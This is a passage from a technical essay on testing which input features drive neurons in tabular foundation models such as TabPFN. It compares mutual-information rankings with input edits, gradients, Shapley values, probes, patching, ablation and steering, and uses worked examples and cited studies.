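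The objection by Haufe and colleagues still matters when we describe the neuron. An experiment that raises X2 would correctly show that the activation falls. But "active when X2 is low" would be a poor description, because in real samples the neuron is just as active when X2 is high. The neuron tracks S, and we can only see this by combining how it responds to changed inputs with how the inputs vary together in the data.

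*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises another objection to changing one entry at a time. In the real world, changing one feature may change another. The paper therefore separates a feature's total effect on a prediction into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose fever speeds up the heart and a neuron copies the heart-rate entry. Fever has no direct effect on the neuron, since changing the temperature entry does nothing to it. Fever does have an indirect effect, because bringing down a patient's fever would slow the heart and lower the heart-rate entry. We can't calculate the indirect effect from the network alone, because we also need to know how fever affects heart rate in patients. The direct effect depends on the network and the inputs we give it, so it is the effect to look for when asking what drives a neuron.

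### When the ranking is right

Association does identify the drivers under some conditions, which are easier to meet for a network than for a hospital because we know every input to the network. Suppose the activations come from unlabelled rows and the labelled rows stay the same, so that the activation depends only on the patient's own features. Suppose also that the variables are discrete and we know the true scores.

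If the neuron depends on only one feature, that feature determines the activation and gets the highest possible score, H(A). No proxy can score higher, although an exact copy would tie. This is true in any group of samples where the activation varies, so selecting patients by diagnosis doesn't change it. Proxies may still take the lower places on the list. If the other features are independent of the driver in the samples used, they all score zero and the whole ranking is right.

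If the neuron depends on several features, there are still no false positives as long as all the inputs are mutually independent. When the neuron doesn't depend on X2, its activation is computed only from features independent of X2, so X2 scores zero. A feature that drives the neuron can also score zero, for example when the neuron computes the exclusive-or of two features. This can't happen if the activation is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, so the features with positive scores are then exactly the drivers. Ranking them by score may not rank them by the size of their effects, because a flag that is rarely set has a low maximum score however strongly it affects the neuron.

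Hospital features are not independent. In principle, we can still find the drivers by scoring each feature conditional on all the others:

I(X;A | all other inputs)

With the other inputs fixed, only a change in X can change the activation, so a proxy scores zero. Here are the results for the three examples, with only the circulatory patients included for the selection effect:

| Example | Feature | Score on its own, in bits | Score given the other input | Drives the neuron? |
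|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | X1 | 1 | 0.469 | Yes |
| Proxy | X2 | 0.531 | 0 | No |
| Selection effect | X1 | 0.918 | 0.667 | Yes |
| Selection effect | X2 | 0.252 | 0 | No |
| Suppressor | X1 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Suppressor | X2 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The conditional score is above zero for every driver and zero for every other feature. But it requires patients who differ in one feature and have the same values for the rest. With 64 features, few pairs of patients will match this closely. If two columns are exact copies, no patients can differ in only one of them, and both columns score zero even if the neuron depends on one. More data of the same kind would not solve this, but running the network on edited rows would.

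A mutual-information list is still a source of hypotheses, and it takes little computation to produce. A researcher can calculate such lists for thousands of neurons from stored activations, without running the network again. Haufe and colleagues describe features that score highly under methods meeting their requirement as "sensible starting points" for further work.

A proxy on the list leads the researcher to run one unnecessary experiment. A missing driver is more serious, because someone who tests only the listed features won't discover it. In the suppressor example, they would confirm that X1 affects the neuron but never learn that the neuron subtracts X2.

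## Testing whether the listed features drive the neuron

To find out whether oxygen saturation drives neuron 49, we can edit a patient's recorded saturation, leave everything else in the table alone and see whether the activation changes. For an unlabelled row in TabPFN, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the row and record the neuron's activation.
2. Replace one feature's entry with another value. Keep the row's other entries and all the labelled example rows as they are.
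3. Run the network again and record how much the activation changed.
4. Repeat this for many rows and replacement values, and average the changes.
5. Do the same for every other feature, rank the features by average change, and compare this ranking with the one by mutual information.

The test has to cover all 64 features, or it would miss any suppressor that isn't on the list. It rules out proxies, because editing them doesn't change the neuron's activation.

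This test takes more computation than a mutual-information ranking, but still not much. Unlabelled rows in TabPFN don't influence each other, so the edited copies can go into the table as extra unlabelled rows. With 100 patients and ten replacement values per feature, that makes 64,000 rows. The test also avoids the upward bias of mutual-information estimates, because the network returns the same activation for the same input, apart from rounding. A change larger than rounding error in a single row is therefore enough to show that the edit affects the neuron. Finding no change is weaker evidence, because the feature might matter in rows we didn't try.

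### How the order can reverse

The neuron in the earlier example is A = X1(1 + X2), where X1 is a history of heart disease, which also defines the concept, and X2 is a high heart rate. Switching X1 on raises the activation from 0 to 1 if the heart rate is normal and from 0 to 2 if it is high, an average increase of 1.5. Switching X2 on adds 1 if the patient has a history of heart disease and nothing otherwise, an average increase of 0.5. The test therefore ranks X1 above X2, as the feature–activation scores did (1 bit for X1 and 0.5 bits for X2). The within-concept scores gave the opposite order, with 0 bits for X1 and 1 bit for X2.

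The test also measures the size of an effect, which mutual information does not. For the earlier variant X1(1 + X2/1000), switching X2 on adds only 0.0005 on average.

However, positive and negative changes can cancel. For the exclusive-or neuron, switching one input on adds 1 to the activation when the other input is off and subtracts 1 when it is on. The average change is zero, even though every edit changed the activation. It is therefore better to rank features by the average absolute change and report the signed average separately.

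### Choosing the replacement values

Even for the neuron A = X1(1 + X2), the result depends on where the new values come from. Here are the average sizes of the change among patients with the concept, who all have X1 = 1:

| Replacement | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite value | 1.5 | 1 |
| The value of a random patient | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The value of a random patient with the concept | 0 | 0.5 |

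Both the last row and the within-concept score put X2 first because X1 doesn't vary among these patients. A test of a within-concept list should therefore draw the replacements from all patients, even if the edited rows all belong to patients with the concept.

Random draws also favour common flags. If 2% of patients have a flag, a random replacement changes it in only 3.9% of rows. If each change shifts the activation by 5, the average shift across all rows is about 0.2. A flag that half of patients have would average 0.25 even if each change shifted the activation by only 0.5. Switching each flag to its opposite value in every row removes this bias. For measurements, an analyst can compare the effects of a fixed step, such as from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

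Independent draws can create impossible rows, such as three emergency visits in the past month but none in the past year. The network still returns an activation for such a row, but that activation is weak evidence of how the neuron behaves for real patients. Drawing the replacement from patients with similar values for the other features can reduce this problem, but it makes the effects of correlated features look smaller. For the earlier neuron that copies X1, with a fever flag that agrees with X1 in 90% of patients, an independent draw changes X1 in 50% of rows, while a draw from patients with the same fever flag changes it in only 18%. If the table contains an exact copy of X1, the matched draw never changes X1, so X1 appears to have no effect even though it is the only feature that drives the neuron.

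Editing features together works better when they have a known relation. For example, adding a visit to the past month should also add one to the three-month and one-year counts. The result then shows the effect of the counts as a group. Editing one count at a time can show which of them the neuron uses, but some of these edits create impossible rows, and we should treat those results with caution.

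Joint edits are also necessary when either of two features is enough to keep the neuron on. One example is the neuron that is on when a patient has arrhythmia, hypertension or both. For a patient with both, deleting either one leaves the neuron on, so single edits have no effect in that row. Deleting both turns it off. An interaction is the joint change minus the sum of the single changes, which is −1 − (0 + 0) = −1 in this case. For A = X1(1 + X2), turning on both inputs from off gives an interaction of 2 − (1 + 0) = 1.

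### Gradients and Shapley values for a neuron

A gradient gives the rate at which the activation changes with each input, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all inputs. For A = X1(1 + X2), the gradient is 1 + X2 with respect to X1 and X1 with respect to X2. The averages over all patients are 1.5 and 0.5, the same as in the direct test.

The gradient and the replacement test agree only because this neuron's formula is so simple. If a neuron is on only when the heart rate exceeds 120, its gradient is zero at every heart rate except 120, where it is undefined. But replacing a heart rate of 80 with 140 still turns the neuron on. For a flag, the gradient describes the effect of moving slightly away from 0 or 1, to a value no real patient could have.

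Integrated gradients avoid part of this problem. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline row to the patient's row, then multiplies each input's average gradient by the change in that input. With a baseline of X1 = X2 = 0 and a patient who has both features, X1 gets 1.5 and X2 gets 0.5, which add up to the activation of 2. Shapley values give the same split. They average each input's contribution over both orders of switching the inputs on, so X1 gets the average of 1 and 2, and X2 gets the average of 1 and 0. Both methods can give a different split if the baseline changes.

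Analysts usually apply these methods to a model's output, but they can use a neuron's activation instead. Shapley values require the output for many subsets of features. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) points out that most models would need retraining on each subset, while TabPFN can run again with only those columns. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also describes this approach, along with variants that mark the other features as missing. Dropping a column removes it from the example rows as well as from the patient's row, so the network may treat the remaining features differently. The resulting change in the neuron's activation is not the effect of the patient's entry alone.

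### Editing the patient or the examples

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) defines a tabular foundation model as a function of a row and a set of example rows, so we can edit a feature in either the row or the examples.

Suppose a neuron computes A = cX, where c is the correlation between feature X and the outcome in the example rows. If c is 0.5, raising a patient's X by 1 raises the activation by 0.5. If we instead shuffle X among the example rows, c falls to about zero, and so does every patient's activation, although no patient's entry changed. Editing a patient's X after the shuffle barely changes the activation. Editing only the patient's row therefore shows whether the feature drives the neuron for a given set of examples, while editing only the examples shows how the neuron's response depends on what the network learned from them.

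A real network can divide its work in a similar way. In *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects*, Aßmann studied ConTextTab, another tabular network, on points in a plane that a straight line divides into two classes. In the first layer, attention between rows extracted the line's direction and threshold from the examples. Attention between columns then worked out the new point's position relative to the line. An experimenter could move the line by changing the examples, or the point by changing the new row.

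In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the patient-row test on predictions. They added irrelevant columns to 42 real regression datasets by shuffling copies of the original columns. They permuted one irrelevant feature among the test rows, kept the examples and the other features fixed, and recorded how much the predictions changed. With seven irrelevant columns for each original one, the median change was over 8.5 times as large for a network called TabDPT as for TabPFN v2. Both networks responded much more strongly to the original features, which confirmed that the test could detect dependence.

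TabPFN's response to irrelevant columns was small but not zero. A test of neuron 49 could therefore include a few shuffled columns as decoys. Oxygen saturation shouldn't be listed as a driver if editing it changes the activation no more than editing a decoy does.

TabPFN's preprocessing is another reason to use decoys. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* explains that this preprocessing adds a "fingerprint" feature to each row. The fingerprint is a number calculated from the row's values, so editing any entry changes it, and a neuron that responds to the fingerprint will seem to respond slightly to every feature. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFN v2 performs just as well without its row signature. Switching it off before recording activations would make the test cleaner.

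The edited rows should be unlabelled test rows, because editing a labelled example row can change the activations of all the other rows, while editing a test row changes only its own. *Inspectable tabular foundation models via in-context kernel learning* explains that the same patient also gets a different vector as an example row than as a test row.

Finally, the test needs repeating with other sets of examples. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave TabPFN v2 many datasets in which the outcome was a weighted sum of two inputs, and trained a probe to read the weights from its activations. The probe did poorly when they ran each dataset separately, but succeeded when they combined the datasets into one table with an extra column identifying each pair of weights. They suspect that the successful probe identified which dataset a row came from instead of reading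 the weights. Either way, the result gives no reason to expect a coordinate to mean the same thing with new examples.

### Editing genes in single cells

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, come closest to the direct test. They studied two networks, scGPT and scVI, whose inputs are the activity levels of a cell's genes, and trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' cell vectors. To find the genes that drive an autoencoder unit, they took these steps:

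1. Take the ten cells in which the unit is most active.
2. For each one, find the three cells with the most similar vectors among those in which the unit is off.
3. Copy one gene's value from a similar cell into the active cell, leave the other genes alone and record how much the unit's activation falls.
4. Average the falls over all 30 pairs of cells, and repeat for every gene.

For scGPT, with 1,200 genes per cell, this takes 36,000 edited cells for each unit. For most units, more than three genes lowered the activation by at least 0.05.

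Using a similar cell keeps the replacement values realistic, although changing one gene at a time can still produce a combination that no cell has. The choice of cell also affects which genes get a score. For the neuron A = X1(1 + X2), a patient with both features has an activation of 2. The most similar patient with the neuron off lacks X1 but still has X2. Copying X1 from that patient lowers the activation by 2, while copying X2 changes nothing because both patients have it. Copying X2 from a patient with neither feature lowers the activation by 1, so X2 gets a score of 1. The nearest inactive case therefore shows what turns the neuron off but can miss features that only make it more active.

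Claye and colleagues compared their lists with differential expression, which ranks genes by how much their levels differ between cells with the unit on and cells with it off. Like mutual information, differential expression measures association. The researchers replaced genes in the order of each ranking and recorded the unit's activation after each step. Activation fell further with their own ranking, which was based on edits. That ranking had an advantage because the comparison used the same kind of replacement that produced it. Even so, the result is evidence that the genes associated with a unit can be a poor guide to what drives it.

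Better lists of drivers didn't always lead to a description. An immunologist examined 20 units and 20 neurons from each network without knowing which were which, using gene scores from the same method. The neurons were harder to interpret than the units, but for nearly half of the units, neither the immunologist nor an automatic search of known biological processes found an interpretation.

Even if a gene drives a unit, it may not regulate anything in a real cell. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines scGPT and a similar network, Geneformer. It reports a perturbation specificity of only 6.2% and concludes that the networks mostly encode which genes are active together, not which genes control others.

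### What probes and patches can show

A probe can show that activations contain information, but the network may not use it. Gupta and colleagues trained TabPFN v2 on rows with z = a·b + c and could read the product a·b from the middle layers, and all three inputs from the label's vector by layer 5. They conclude that TabPFN calculates the product before adding c, but they didn't change any activations to test this. If the label's vector contains copies of the inputs whether or not the network uses them, we should expect many of its neurons to share information with many features.

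Similarly, *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) found that, in artificial data, attention from the label to the features indicates which features directly cause the outcome, but only in later layers. An observer could use these attention weights to infer the direct causes, but showing that the prediction depends on the weights would require changing them.

Biloš and colleagues show that a network can contain information it doesn't use. They disabled part of TabPFN v2's first layer and tried to predict the class from the activations of a later layer. A probe trained on the intact network lost 37.6 percentage points of accuracy, but a new probe trained on the damaged network still did better than chance. Some of the class information had survived in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use. Mutual information resembles the new probe, because the score doesn't change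 when the activations take a different but equally informative form.

Activation patching tests use more directly. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, copies part of the clean activations into the corrupted run, and measures how far the prediction ŷ recovers:

Recovery = (ŷ patched − ŷ corrupted) / (ŷ clean − ŷ corrupted)

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* applied this to TabPFN-2.5 with the same formula, y = a·b + c. Copying the entire output of any layer restored about 100% of the prediction. This recovery was guaranteed because the later layers then receive the same input as in the clean run, so it doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the network distributes information widely.

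Copying smaller parts is more informative if we know what they contain. The paper labels three blocks of the network's internal table a, b and c, and reports that removing block c changed the prediction by only 1%. But feature c accounts for half of the variance of y. The paper says that preprocessing turns the three features into seven columns and groups them in threes, so the blocks can't match a, b and c exactly. Positive and negative changes may also have cancelled each other out. For testing a feature list, editing the original table is safer than editing a block inside the network.

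The choice of corruption can also hide an effect. In a second task, the outcome was the square of the sum of 50 features. Replacing 25 of them with random noise left the average prediction almost unchanged, with a gap of about −0.05, because increases and decreases cancelled. Dividing by this gap made the recovery figures large and unstable. Shifting ten features by 3 gave a usable gap of −1.81.

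The paper also reports the effect of removing individual attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer. In the first layer, two heads concentrated equally strongly on a few blocks. Removing one had the largest effect of any head, while removing the other had almost none. If the same is true of neurons, high selectivity for a concept doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on the neuron.

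Aßmann found that importance can also be spread over many parts of a model. In ConTextTab's first layer, all twelve heads helped to extract the dividing line, and none was dispensable. The last three of the twelve layers accounted for 0.588 of the causal weight in locating the new point relative to the line.

### From the neuron to the prediction

Whether the neuron matters for the prediction is a separate question that depends partly on which layer the neuron is in. Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFN v2 behaves much as if it took a vote among the example rows in its tenth layer, weighted by attention. When they made the attention uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. Neuron 49 is in the eighth layer, so it could influence which examples get the most weight for a patient.

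Neuron 113 is in the last layer, and TabPFN computes its prediction from the label vector alone. If Knauer and Rodner took the neuron from an unlabelled row's label vector, it can affect the prediction only through the small network that produces the output. If they took it from any other vector, it cannot affect the prediction, however strongly it is associated with congenital malformations.

We can measure a neuron's effect by ablation, which means replacing its activation, running the remaining layers and recording the change in the prediction. The replacement is commonly zero, but if a neuron's activations range from 4 to 6, the later layers don't normally receive a zero from it. Using the neuron's average activation, or its activation for another patient, keeps the replacement within that range.

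An ablation also needs a comparison, because removing almost anything may have some effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used autoencoder weights to predict which word each unit promotes in two language models. They tested 100 units per layer by setting each to zero on the text that activated it most. As a control, they removed another unit of matched size that was active at the same position but had no clear associated words. Removing the tested unit changed the predicted word's score more than removing the control did in 88–100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the tested units and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

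Those units add directly to the vector from which the model computes its output, so a large effect on the predicted word was likely. Liu and Deng also note that setting a unit to zero is the wrong test for claims about which inputs activate it. Ablating neuron 49 therefore couldn't confirm its feature list.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call a neuron's sensitivity to the input its receptive field and its effect on the output its projective field. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each hidden neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 contributed to the top-scoring class for each of 50,000 images. A highly active neuron can have a negative contribution, which its activation alone wouldn't reveal.

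They then used an autoencoder to find groups of channels (sets of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) that contributed together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that spider but hardly affected other classes. Across all 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions rather than activations. This supports choosing neurons by their effects if the aim is to control the output, though understanding what a neuron detects still requires the receptive field.

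Steering means adding to activations instead of removing them. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* tried to steer TabPFN-2.5 towards multiplication. It subtracted the average activations without the a·b term from the average with it, then added the result to the first layer's output for new rows. The error didn't improve at any strength, and random directions did no better. The paper attributes the failure to the way TabPFN reads the task from its examples, which leaves no fixed direction for a task. A simpler explanation is that a·b averages zero, being positive for some rows and negative for others, so adding the same vector to every row would be unlikely to supply it. Steering a single neuron towards a higher predicted risk might still work.

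A unit's effect on the output can also differ from what a description of its inputs suggests. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model unit that was active mainly for sentences about business competition, but made the model write about war when amplified. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

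They compared descriptions based on the texts that activate a unit most with two kinds based on outputs. One kind used the words whose scores changed most when they amplified the unit, and the other used the words closest to the unit's direction according to the model's weights. Each description faced two tests:

- In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five gave a higher average activation.
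- In the output test, another language model saw the description and three sets of texts, one written with this unit amplified and two with other units amplified. The description passed if the judge picked the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

For 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of descriptions from activating texts passed the input test, compared with 74% from amplification and 71.2% from the weights. The order reversed in the output test. For autoencoder units in Gemma-2, 49.2% of descriptions from activating texts passed, compared with 54.9% from amplification and 56.5% from the weights. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

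A mutual-information list uses only inputs and activations, so it also doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output. TabPFN doesn't output words, but a description of neuron 49 could include how much the predicted chance of admission changes when the neuron's activation rises by one standard deviation, and for which patients the change is largest.

We can also combine input edits with ablation to measure how much of a feature's influence on the prediction passes through the neuron. Suppose lowering a patient's oxygen saturation raises the predicted chance of admission from 40% to 50%. We run the edited row again but hold neuron 49 at the activation it had before the edit. If the prediction is now 49%, only one of the ten percentage points depended on the change in this neuron. The other nine came through other parts of the model, which can happen even if oxygen saturation is the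 neuron's strongest driver.
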